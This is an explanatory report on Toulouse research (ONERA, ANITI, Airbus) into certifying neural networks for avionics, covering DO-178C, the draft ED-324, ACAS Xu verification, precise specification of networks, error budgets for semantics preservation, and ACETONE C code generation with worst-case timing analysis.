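# ONERA and ANITI research on embedding neural networks in certified avionics

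## What certification asks of a neural network on an aircraft, and who works on it in Toulouse

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on example data. To embed one in certified avionics, engineers put a trained network on an aircraft's computer and show a safety authority that it behaves there as it did on the machines where they trained and tested it. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, has worked on this problem in Toulouse since 2019. Its partners are Airbus and two laboratories, IRIT for computer science and LAAS for systems. Claire Pagetti, a research director at ONERA who specialises in real-time systems and certification, leads the work.

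Inference means running a trained network on an input to produce an output, with no further learning. In this work, the networks only perform inference in flight. They are mostly feed-forward, meaning that data passes through a fixed series of layers and never loops back. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The code for inference is therefore a long, nearly fixed sequence of multiplications and additions.

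### The Toulouse group

ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence, organises its research in chairs, which are teams built around a few lead researchers. Pagetti's first chair began in 2019. ANITI's launch slides, *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* (2019), list three aims: analysing the safety of systems that contain AI, developing a way to program them with real-time and certification constraints in mind, and eventually proposing certification objectives. The chair's first example was a camera system that works out its own position on an airport.

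Four years later the chair was called CertifAI. According to ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), its members were Pagetti, Kevin Delmas and Charles Lesire of ONERA, Jérémie Guiochet of LAAS, Thomas Carle of IRIT, Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus, and Mohammed Belcaid of the software company CS. They worked on four use cases: the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, emergency landing of a drone in a city, camera-based landing of an aircraft, and detection of intruder drones. According to Pagetti's *towards AI-based applications certification*, the chair's main results include its part in drafting new industry guidance and an implementation process that preserves the trained network's semantics and lets engineers bound its running time.

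The current chair, CertifEmbAI, has Pagetti, Ducoffe and Gauffriau as principal investigators and Carle, Delmas and Guiochet as co-chairs. ANITI names Airbus as the main industrial partner, with Airbus Helicopters and CS Group alongside, and sets the chair four challenges:

- to train networks with the target hardware and the later verification already in view;
- to describe a trained network so precisely that it can pass between tools without changing its meaning;
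- to verify networks with formal methods before flight and watch them with runtime monitors during it;
- to deploy them predictably on complex hardware, where the chair's products include ACETONE, a generator of C code.

The chair also contributes to LARD, an open dataset of runway images for camera-based landing.

Several of the same people sit in the certification workgroup of DEEL, a Franco-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) dates the group's start to April 2019. Its early contributors came from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental, the railway company SNCF and the French defence procurement agency, among others. They spent much of their early effort on 48 sessions in which certification specialists and AI specialists explained their fields to each other. In March 2021 the group published the white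 paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. The paper lists properties that would make a learned system easier to certify, such as robustness, repeatability and auditability, and seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. Most of these concern what a network has learned. The chair's implementation work begins after a network has passed those checks.

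### What DO-178C demands of ordinary software

In certification, an authority evaluates the applicant's argument that a system meets the regulations. The accepted way to make that argument is to follow a mature standard, which for airborne software is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). The amount of work required depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must exercise |
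|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and every decision, with each condition shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | No set amount |

At the upper levels, developers write requirements for the software, refine them into more detailed ones, and write code from those. Traceability means that each piece of code can be linked to the requirement it implements, and each requirement to its code. A reviewer can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which are equally undesirable on an aircraft.

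The developers then test the executable program that will run on the aircraft. They derive the tests from the requirements and afterwards measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. A line that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code.

Finally, the program has to fit in memory and finish on time. The relevant measure of time is the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long the program can take on given hardware for any input. Timing a thousand runs does not establish this bound, since a later run may be slower. The bound should also be tight, because if it is ten times the real worst case, the designer has to reserve ten times the processor time the program needs.

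### Where a trained network fits badly

DO-178C assumes that people write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that a neural network's intended behaviour emerges from training on data instead of from written "shall" statements. Engineers can trace a line of autopilot code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for an individual weight because nobody can tell what it means.

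Structural coverage fails in a different way. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100 percent, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. That nearly fixed sequence of arithmetic has almost no branches, so a run can skip almost none of the code. The measure still works as defined, but it no longer helps distinguish good test sets from bad ones.

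Another difficulty, less discussed and closer to the Toulouse work, is moving a trained network onto the aircraft. Data scientists train networks with high-performance tools and languages that may be unsuitable for a safety-critical computer. The aircraft runs a reimplementation on much smaller hardware, which can differ from the original in subtle ways. Evidence gathered on the original applies to the reimplementation only if someone shows that the differences are harmless.

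Time and memory requirements are easier to meet. A feed-forward network performs roughly the same operations whatever the input, so on a simple processor its running time is easier to bound than that of much ordinary software.

### The W-shaped life cycle

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap, and Pagetti's group takes part in it. The committee's draft is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and the draft puts two of these Vs side by side.

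In the first V, a team defines the conditions in which the network will operate, collects and prepares data, trains the network, and verifies that it performs well enough. The result is the trained model. In the second V, engineers reproduce that model on the aircraft's hardware and software. The result is the target model, which includes the implemented network and the platform and configuration that run it. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, describes an unambiguous written specification of the network that links the two. The implementation starts from this specification and must preserve its meaning.

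Under this arrangement, the description of the network counts as a specification, so the line of C that multiplies by a weight can be traced to that description, even though the weight itself still traces to no functional need. Engineers assess whether the network is the right one in the first V, using statistical evidence. DO-178C can largely handle checking that the code computes that network, and the draft leaves both DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, unchanged. Valot and colleagues note that if the second V succeeds, engineers do not have to repeat on the aircraft computer the verification they did at the end of training.

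Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers cannot check the fidelity of the implemented network at the level of a single software or hardware item, and have to assess it after integrating the network into the larger system or software. So ordinary software practice does not cover all of the second V, and the Toulouse implementation work is largely an attempt to supply what it lacks.

### Which functions the guidance covers, and where it stands

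The draft ED-324 and the concept paper behind the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) early guidance cover only functions whose failure is at most "Major", which means levels C and D. The first issue of ED-324 is also limited to supervised networks that no longer change once deployed, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An applicant cannot use ED-324 for a function that the hazard analysis puts above level C. This limit is a compromise, because the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. An applicant cannot avoid the limit by placing a network inside a larger system, since EASA does not reduce the level for that.

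In its 2019 slides, ANITI rated an undetected wrong position from the airport camera system as Hazardous, because the vehicle might hit people or other vehicles. That rating allows at most one such failure in ten million flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The present guidance would therefore exclude this system, which was the chair's first example. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a small network that suggests altitudes to the pilot, seems closer to what the guidance covers. Collins chose it as a level D trial, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has approved a means of compliance for it.

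As of December 2026, ED-324 is still a draft. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and brought about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the text to the public from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE (2026) listed the standard in its annual report as under development. The latest target on the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, is 31 December 2026, which could also slip, with a volume of use cases to follow in June 2027.

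EASA's rules are unfinished too. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says is meant to provide detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for individual aviation domains. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) said it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

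The concept paper has moved faster. Issue 2 dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Until the rules exist, applicants in Europe negotiate special conditions with the agency case by case, based on the concept paper. The Toulouse group therefore has to design methods before the wording of the objectives they must meet is final.

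### ACAS Xu

The group's most developed example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance, bearing and heading of an intruding aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time left before they are at the same altitude. The original design looks up the advisory in precomputed tables that take up about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer.

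Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with neural networks. The group studied a set of 45 small, fully connected networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. ANITI puts the memory for all of them at 3 megabytes, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. With five inputs and five outputs, each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, so all 45 have roughly 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

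Pagetti calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation for a certification study, because the tables give the right answer for every input. The group worked with the DEEL workgroup and Collins to compare networks against these tables. They divided the possible encounters into small boxes, each covering a range of distances, angles and so on. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give there also appears in the tables somewhere in that box. The test is slightly lenient, because the network may give an advisory from the tables at the wrong point in the box, but smaller boxes make it stricter.

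With both speeds held fixed, there were 304,000 boxes. The original networks passed in 84 percent of them after five days of computing. Three other versions passed in between 90 and 94 percent, and one of these needed only 26 minutes. With the speeds free to vary, the number of boxes rose to about 36 million. The best version passed in 93.4 percent after 29 days, while the estimated computing time for the original networks was more than a year.

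A pass rate of 93 percent leaves more than two million boxes without a guarantee. The networks may give a wrong advisory in some of these boxes; in others, the solver's approximation may have been too coarse to prove that the advisory was correct. Either way, the networks cannot be used alone, so the group proposed a hybrid architecture, which Mathieu Damour, Pagetti and others presented in 2021. It uses the networks where they match the tables well and a safety net as a backup where they do not. The 3 megabytes cover only the networks, so the actual memory saving depends on how much the safety net has to store.

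The group built a simulator around this architecture, tried shrinking the networks further, and wrote out a W-shaped development process with part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. How far the method applies to other systems is less certain. A system that detects runways in camera images, for example, has no table of right answers to fall back on, and there are far too many possible images to divide into boxes.

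## Describing the trained network and setting how closely the aircraft version must match it

Two programs can implement the same trained network and still give different outputs. Before engineers can apply results such as the ACAS Xu pass rates to the version on an aircraft computer, they have to specify the network exactly and then decide how much difference in outputs they will accept.

### Why a model file is not yet a specification

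Training produces a file with the weights and a list of layers. That is enough to run the network, but not to determine its output to the last digit.

One reason is that the computer rounds every result to fit a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. If a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1, then (a + b) + c is 0 + 1 = 1. But in a + (b + c), the exact value of b + c is −99,999,999. The available numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the final sum is 0. Networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, so the results usually differ only in the last digits. Still, a single neuron may add hundreds of products, and the file does not record the order in which to add them.

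Results can also differ for functions such as the exponential, because software usually approximates them with polynomials and two libraries may use different ones. The compiler can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. It may also keep an intermediate result in a register with extra precision, or move it to memory, where the extra digits are lost.

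Other differences are much larger than those from rounding. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) compares how two popular training frameworks, Keras and PyTorch, handle max pooling, a layer that slides a small window over an image and keeps the largest value at each position. Keras pads the image only on the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally, so an engineer who assumes the wrong convention builds a different network. With a two-by-two window, the first window in Keras covers four real pixels, while in PyTorch, with one pixel of padding on each edge, it covers one real pixel and three padding values.

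The Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD) is the specification that links the two Vs of the draft ED-324. It has to define every operation and the rules for combining them. It does not depend on the training framework, and it leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate.

### Four levels of description

The guidance does not prescribe how detailed the MLMD must be. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each including the ones before it.

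| Level | What the description fixes | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| SL0, mathematics | The function of each layer over ideal numbers, and how the layers connect | Number format and all rounding |
| SL1, number formats | The type of every number, and what happens when a result is out of range | Order of additions, approximated functions |
| SL2, order of operations | The sequence of all elementary operations, and the approximation behind each function | Fused operations, extra precision in registers, rounding mode |
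| SL3, mapping to hardware | The register, memory or arithmetic unit for each step, and the rounding mode | Nothing: outputs agree bit for bit |

SL0 takes little effort because textbook equations are enough, but it does not define the result of 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers, whose maximum is 127. SL1 requires a defined result for every operation, although the IEEE 754 standard already provides most of these for floating-point numbers.

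At SL2 the description becomes long, because it writes out each matrix multiplication as an ordered list of operations on two numbers. The author can pick an order that keeps rounding errors small, such as adding numbers in pairs, but the implementer can no longer rearrange the operations to suit the processor.

SL3 ties the description to one compiler, its settings and one processor. To match the trained model at this level, engineers have to reverse-engineer the training framework, and their result is valid for only one version of that framework. The information they need may not even be available. Gauffriau and colleagues could not establish which convolution algorithm PyTorch was using, and suspected an undocumented rule that picks the fastest one for the hardware.

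### From NNEF to ONNX

For their 2023 paper, Gauffriau and colleagues chose to write the description in the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), a file format that the industry consortium Khronos maintains. An NNEF description has a readable text file for the computation and separate data files for the weights. Each line of text is one instruction with all its settings written out, including the padding on each side. A reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the line it implements.

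NNEF did not formally define how a series of instructions executes. The group added a definition using Petri nets, a standard notation for processes that wait on one another. Each variable is a place, each instruction is a transition, and a token in a place means the variable is ready. An instruction can run once all its inputs have tokens. The net therefore defines all the legal orders of execution, and a program respects the description if it follows one of them.

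The researchers also extended the syntax so that designers can split a network across several hardware or software items, with explicit instructions for sending and receiving data. In a trial on an NVIDIA Xavier board, they ran 100 random inputs through hand-written code and a PyTorch version of the same description. The average error was about 1e-7 (one ten-millionth), close to the limit of 32-bit precision.

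The Petri net specifies the order in which layers run, but not the order of the additions inside each layer. In a feed-forward network, only the order of the additions can change the numerical results, because a layer gives the same result whenever it runs. The extension is therefore mainly useful for scheduling and does not solve the rounding problem.

NNEF also has a small community and few tools, as Gauffriau and colleagues acknowledged. By 2025 the group had moved to ONNX, which most training frameworks can export. ONNX consists of a model of the computation graph, a set of data types and a set of built-in operators. Valot and colleagues rate it as roughly SL0. Its operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. For example, as of September 2024, the documentation described the convolution operator in a single sentence with no mathematics, according to *Neural Network Verification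 is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). ONNX also does not define what happens on overflow, although it records each number's type.

Exporting a network to ONNX can introduce errors. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied failures in the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow, and found that crashes and incorrect model behaviour were the common symptoms. Silent changes to the network are harder to notice than crashes, and they make the specification wrong, so code that follows it faithfully will also be wrong. Valot and colleagues also had to adjust their exported files every time, because the code generators accept only some ONNX operators. They conclude that someone has to review the transformed model unless the tool is qualified or has a long enough record in service.

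### The SONNX safety profile

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group, formed in 2024, is trying to close these gaps by giving a subset of ONNX a precise meaning. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research agency CEA. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the group had announced no release date and that ONNX still had no formal semantics.

The work so far consists of worked examples. The SONNX repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers a limited set of operators. For each one, the contributors write an explanation in words, formulas and examples, then a formal definition in the proof tool Why3. They then write a concrete version, prove that it satisfies the definition, and extract C code from it. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a second 2026 paper does the same for the computation graph,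 with a formal definition that allows several execution orders, much like the Petri net, and a concrete version that follows one of them.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, call the approach promising but object that the profile is a proprietary format the machine learning community has not adopted, and that fixing each operator's algorithm rules out optimisations for particular hardware. Valot is also a co-author of a SONNX paper. The first objection may be too strong, since Jenn, in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, listed staying within the ONNX standard among the group's aims. Critical Software suggests using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. This would allow optimisation, but the engineers would again need to decide how far the faster version may deviate.

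### Semantics preservation as an error budget

Valot and colleagues answered that question in 2025 with a definition based on the accuracy checks that the trained model has passed. Each check uses a metric, such as the mean absolute error, to compare the network's outputs with the true values on a test set, and sets a limit R. The target model preserves the semantics if it implements the MLMD and meets every limit that the trained model meets. Its individual outputs may therefore differ from the trained model's.

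An applicant could show this by repeating all the verification on the aircraft computer. This gives the most direct evidence, but it requires the true values and the full set of metrics, and if the verification fails, the engineers must find out what went wrong in the implementation. Bit-exact replication avoids the repetition but requires SL3. Gabreau and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu in 2024, and Valot and colleagues judged the work laborious because so many parts of the training software affect the result.

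Their own method lies between these two:

1. For each metric, the designers reserve a budget g. The trained model has to reach R − g instead of R, or R + g for scores where higher is better.
2. The implementers derive an error margin ε, the largest difference between the two models' outputs that can use up no more than g.
3. They take the smallest ε over all the metrics, run both models on the same inputs, and check that the outputs never differ by more than that.

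If the trained model's largest error is at most e, and the target model differs from the trained model by at most ε, then the target model's largest error is at most e + ε. The budget therefore equals the margin, g = ε, and the same holds for the mean absolute error.

For classification, the engineers find ε by numerical search instead of a formula. They shift the scores from which the network picks a class by different values of ε, recompute the accuracy each time, and choose the largest value that stays within the budget. For object detection, they move the corners of each predicted box by ε in the least favourable direction and recompute the precision.

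The last step uses the trained model as the reference, so it requires no true values. A software team can carry it out without the data scientists, and can use inputs whose correct outputs are unknown.

### Two helicopter networks

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews work with a pessimistic sum of the empty weight, fuel, crew and payload. Airbus Helicopters trained a network to estimate the weight from flight data instead. The network takes 20 measurements at each of 16 points in time. It passes them through three LSTM layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, and then through a fully connected layer.

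The designers checked the trained model on 4,288 samples. One of their eight metrics was R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates account for, where 1 is a perfect score. The model reached 0.841 against a required 0.83, so the budget was 0.011. This gave a margin of ε = 0.008, the smallest of the eight metrics.

Neither of the open-source code generators in the study, ACETONE and onnx2c, supported LSTM layers. The researchers rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from that. They ran the code on an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems, with compiler optimisation switched off. To try other number formats, they used a modified ONNX interpreter on an Intel server.

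| Number format | Platform | Largest deviation from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 7e-7 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 7e-7 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 3e-3 | Yes |
| BF16 | Server | 2e-2 | No |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 4e-4 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 2e-3 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 2e-2 | No |
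| 10-bit integer | Server | 3e-2 | No |

The C code on the T1042 is more than 10,000 times closer to the trained model than required. Its deviation is the same as the server's, so moving to the embedded processor lost almost no accuracy. The choice of number format matters far more. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and has 8 binary digits of precision, compared with 11 for FP16. That difference in precision determines whether the network passes here, although neither format ran on the embedded processor.

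The second network estimates the mechanical loads on a helicopter. It has three fully connected layers, which both generators support. On 2,000 samples it reached an R² of 0.821 against a required 0.8, giving ε = 0.015. The C code from ACETONE and from onnx2c deviated by at most 7e-7 on the T1042, so both passed easily. (The results also mark BF16 and 14-bit integers as failures with a printed deviation of 1e-2, which is below the limit, so those two entries are unreliable.)

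### Where the argument is weaker

The method compares the models only on sampled inputs. Running the whole test set is enough to support a claim about accuracy on that set, but the target model could deviate by more than ε on other inputs, and the experiments don't prove a bound on that deviation. Valot and colleagues say they used the test set for simplicity. They suggest adding to the MLMD a limit on the probability of exceeding ε, which might require specially chosen inputs to check. They also think EASA's objective, which confines this verification to the test set, may be insufficient.

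The formulas for the mean squared error and R² also have a mathematical problem. If δ is the trained model's error on a sample and d is the target model's further deviation, the target model's squared error on that sample is (δ + d)² = δ² + 2dδ + d². The average of d² over the samples is at most ε². The appendix to the 2025 paper limits the average of dδ to ε times the size of the Bias, which is the average of δ with its sign.

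Positive and negative errors cancel in the Bias, so this limit can be too low. Suppose the trained model is 0.1 too high on one of two samples and 0.1 too low on the other. The Bias is zero, so the formula limits the growth in mean squared error to ε². But if the target model deviates from the trained model by ε in the same direction as each error, the mean squared error grows by 0.2ε + ε². The limit that always holds is 2ε times the mean absolute error, plus ε².

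The appendix does not prove the lower limit. The limit would hold if the deviations were unrelated to the trained model's errors, which is plausible for rounding but needs evidence. The appendix comes closest to stating this condition in a related formula for explained variance, where it assumes that the average deviation tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

The correction shrinks the margins considerably. For the weight estimator, the published figures imply a variance of about 0.031 in the true values, so the R² budget of 0.011 lets the mean squared error grow by about 0.00035. With the Bias of 0.017, solving ε² + 2 × 0.017ε = 0.00035 gives the published ε of 0.008. Replacing the Bias with the mean absolute error of 0.053 lowers ε to about 0.003. For the loads network, where the Bias is almost zero, the same correction lowers ε from 0.015 to about 0.003.

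The C code on the T1042 still passes by a factor of several thousand, so the main result holds. The FP16 version of the weight estimator has a deviation of 3e-3, which is now too close to the limit to tell whether it passes. Its designers could find out by computing its R² directly, since they have the true values for the test set.

### Bit-accurate replication in 2026

In their 2026 study of a newer weight estimator, Valot and colleagues dropped the error margin and required identical outputs. The new network has a single bidirectional LSTM layer, which reads 14 flight parameters forwards and backwards in time during takeoff. They replaced its sigmoid functions with a clamp, which cuts values off at 0 and 1. They did this for speed and to keep intermediate values within known ranges. The clamp also avoids the sigmoid's exponential, which has to be approximated and so makes exact replication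 harder.

They tested nine builds across two processors, three compilers and two number formats, and eight reproduced the trained model exactly on the test set. The ninth used 32-bit floating point, and its compiler had inserted fused multiply-add instructions. Its outputs matched once they turned on a strict option that disables these instructions. Exact replication therefore seems more practical than the 2025 paper suggested, at least for a small network built from simple operations. However, four of the nine builds use 16-bit integers and can match only a reference that uses the same integer arithmetic. The paper does not describe how to produce that reference.

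When the outputs are identical, the accuracy results carry over without any formula, so the problem with the Bias does not arise. However, the comparison covers only the test inputs. To check for overflow, the authors used interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the values each layer can produce across the whole permitted range of inputs. They used those limits to show that every intermediate value fits its number format for all permitted inputs, but this does not show that the outputs match.

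## Generating C code that can be traced and timed on one core

Once a network's description is fixed, the Toulouse group uses its generator ACETONE ("Avionics C code generator for Neural Networks") to write the program that computes it. Iryna De Albuquerque Silva developed ACETONE at ONERA during a doctorate under Pagetti and Carle. ISAE-SUPAERO's notice of the thesis defence, *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), lists four objectives: a precise description of the network, semantics preservation and traceability down to the executable, a predictable running time, and efficient use of the hardware. The last two can conflict because many common ways to speed up a program also make it harder to analyse.

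### From a model file to a C program

One of the group's test networks for ACAS Xu has five inputs, hidden layers of 128, 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and five outputs, according to the group's paper in *Session des doctorants* (2021), the doctoral-session proceedings of ETR, a French summer school on real-time systems. The network has 5×128 + 128×128 + 128×64 + 64×32 + 32×16 + 16×5 = 27,856 weights. Adding one bias for each of the 373 hidden and output neurons gives 28,229 parameters, or about 113 kB in 32-bit floating point. An inference uses each weight once, so it takes 27,856 multiply-add steps.

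Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe how the tool now works:

1. A parser reads the model file, which can be in ONNX, in the H5 format of Keras, in NNet or in JSON. It builds one Python object per layer, recording the layer's operation, where its inputs come from and where its output goes.
2. A scheduler orders the layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
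3. The generator goes down this list and prints each layer from a C template. Users can replace the default template with their own.
4. The printed layers follow one another in a single inference function, with a few lines between them that pass each output on to the next layer.

An ordinary compiler then turns the C into a binary. For the third layer of the example, which has 128 inputs and 64 neurons, the C amounts to something like this simplified version:

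```c
for (int i = 0; i < 64; ++i) {
    float sum = bias_3[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 128; ++j)
        sum += weights_3[i][j] * input_3[j];
    output_3[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

A reviewer can match this block to one layer of the description, and the inner loop fixes the order of the additions. A reshape layer needs no code because it only relabels the dimensions of an array that the program stores as a flat list. The 2021 prototype instead used the same 93 lines of C for every network and generated only the sizes and weights. That left very little code to review, but no part of it corresponded to a particular layer.

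The arrays have fixed sizes and are allocated before the program starts. Engineers can therefore calculate in advance how much memory the program needs, and it never has to request more in flight, when a request could fail or take an unpredictable amount of time. The loops also have a fixed number of iterations, which makes it possible to bound the running time.

The group compiles its code with optimisation switched off. An optimising compiler may merge, reorder or unroll loops, so that the instructions no longer correspond line by line to the C and the loop counts an engineer read from the source may be wrong for the binary. It can also change the rounding. DO-178C requires extra checks on machine code that does not trace to the source, but only at level A, so switching optimisation off is a cautious choice for the levels that the draft ED-324 covers. It also slows the code, because unoptimised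 code keeps moving values between the processor's registers and memory.

### Bounding the running time

OTAWA, IRIT's tool for computing WCET bounds, works on the compiled binary without running it. It needs a model of the processor and a file of "flow facts", mainly the largest number of times each loop can repeat. It first cuts the binary into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps in the middle. It uses the processor model to work out the longest time *t* each block can take. It then looks for the execution counts *x* that maximize the sum of *t* × *x* over all blocks. The counts have to respect the loop limits and form a path the program could take.

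If one multiply-add in the example network takes at most *m* cycles, including loop overhead, and the remaining work for each neuron takes at most *n*, the bound is 27,856*m* + 373*n* cycles, plus a little for each layer. With invented values of 10 and 20 cycles for *m* and *n*, this comes to about 286,000 cycles, or 2.9 milliseconds on a 100 MHz processor. The input can affect the path only where the program replaces negative sums with zero, so the counts overstate the work only slightly, and any looseness in the bound comes mostly from the hardware model.

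*Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, a set of slides by De Albuquerque Silva (2021), gives this network's WCET as 136,677,250 cycles. The slides omit the number of inferences covered, but according to the accompanying ETR paper, the analysis ran over 1,000 test samples. That works out to about 137,000 cycles per inference and 4.9 per multiply-add. If the figure were for one inference, each multiply-add would take about 4,900 cycles, which is implausible.

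Even so, the figures are hard to use as a time budget. The same division gives 2.3 cycles per multiply-add for the ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons, and 26 for the largest network in the study. The largest network uses double precision, which is slower, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. And 2.3 cycles is very little time to load two numbers, multiply them and add the result. The experiment does show that OTAWA can analyse the generated code, and according to the paper the analysis was instantaneous.

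A more serious limit is that OTAWA has no model of the group's main test processor, the ARM Cortex-A15 in a Texas Instruments Keystone II, so the group could measure times on that chip but not compute bounds for it. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues instead compiled the code for the lpc2138, a simpler ARM chip that OTAWA supports, and computed the bounds for that. On one core, their test network, based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, had a bound of 29.0 billion cycles on the lpc2138 and a measured time of 2.42 billion cycles on the Cortex-A15. This twelvefold gap includes both the difference between the chips and any pessimism in the analysis, so it can't be used to judge how tight the bound is.

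### Comparison with Keras2C and uTVM

Keras2C is an open-source tool that also turns Keras networks into C. The ETR paper compared it with the ACETONE prototype on the two kinds of ACAS Xu network, "decreasing" (the example network) and "regular" (six layers of 50 neurons).

| | ACETONE prototype | Keras2C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from Keras, decreasing | 0.004642 | 0.004639 |
| Largest difference from Keras, regular | 0 | 0 |
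| Average time, decreasing | 0.80 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Average time, regular | 0.37 ms | 0.020 ms |
| Binary size, decreasing | 160 kB | 679 kB |
| Bound from OTAWA | Yes | No |

The paper calls Keras2C's times "slightly better", and its abstract describes the two tools as equally efficient. But by its figures, Keras2C was 25 times faster on the decreasing network and 18 times faster on the regular one. The group measured the times with a standard C function that it considered unreliable, and the paper doesn't give the compiler settings. The true gap may therefore be smaller, though it's hard to see how the two tools could be equally efficient.

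The difference of about 0.0046 on the decreasing network is also large for 32-bit numbers. The researchers were surprised that networks of irregular shape produced any difference, and planned to investigate. Since two separately written C programs deviate from Keras by almost the same amount, the cause may well be how Keras computes the result. The paper doesn't give the range of the scores, so it is unclear whether a difference of this size matters. The difference would change the advisory only where the two leading scores are nearly equal.

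The prototype's clearest advantage over Keras2C was that its code could be timed. OTAWA could not bound the execution time of Keras2C code because it calls library functions for which the group had no loop counts. It also allocates memory at run time for large networks. This does not rule out timing analysis of Keras2C code elsewhere. The same paper cites another team that ran it on Patmos, a processor built for predictable timing whose tools include a WCET analyser.

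The full version of *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with uTVM, a version of the TVM machine learning compiler for small devices, and came with a software package that lets others repeat part of the accuracy tests. A later talk, *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023), lists the test networks as ACAS Xu, the image classifiers LeNet and AlexNet, and AudioNet. The speakers rated the framework as competitive with existing tools on semantics preservation, WCET, measured time and memory layout, but acknowledged that its original convolutional layers "were not really efficient".

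### Turning convolution into matrix multiplication

A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels under them and adds up the products. These layers take up most of the running time of image networks. In the GoogLeNet test, the 14 convolutional layers account for 99 percent of both the OTAWA bound and the measured single-core time.

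ACETONE's first version computed convolutions directly with six nested loops. The alternative is to rearrange the data so that the whole layer becomes one matrix multiplication, or GEMM. Take a three-by-three image with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and a two-by-two kernel with the rows 1 0 and 0 1. The kernel fits in four positions. Writing the four pixels under it at each position as a column gives:

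```
                  | 1  2  4  5 |
[ 1  0  0  1 ]  × | 2  3  5  6 |  =  [ 6  8  12  14 ]
                  | 4  5  7  8 |
                  | 5  6  8  9 |
```

The first result, 6, is 1 + 5, the same value you get by placing the kernel on the top left corner. A layer usually has many kernels, and each one adds a row to the matrix on the left, so a single multiplication applies them all.

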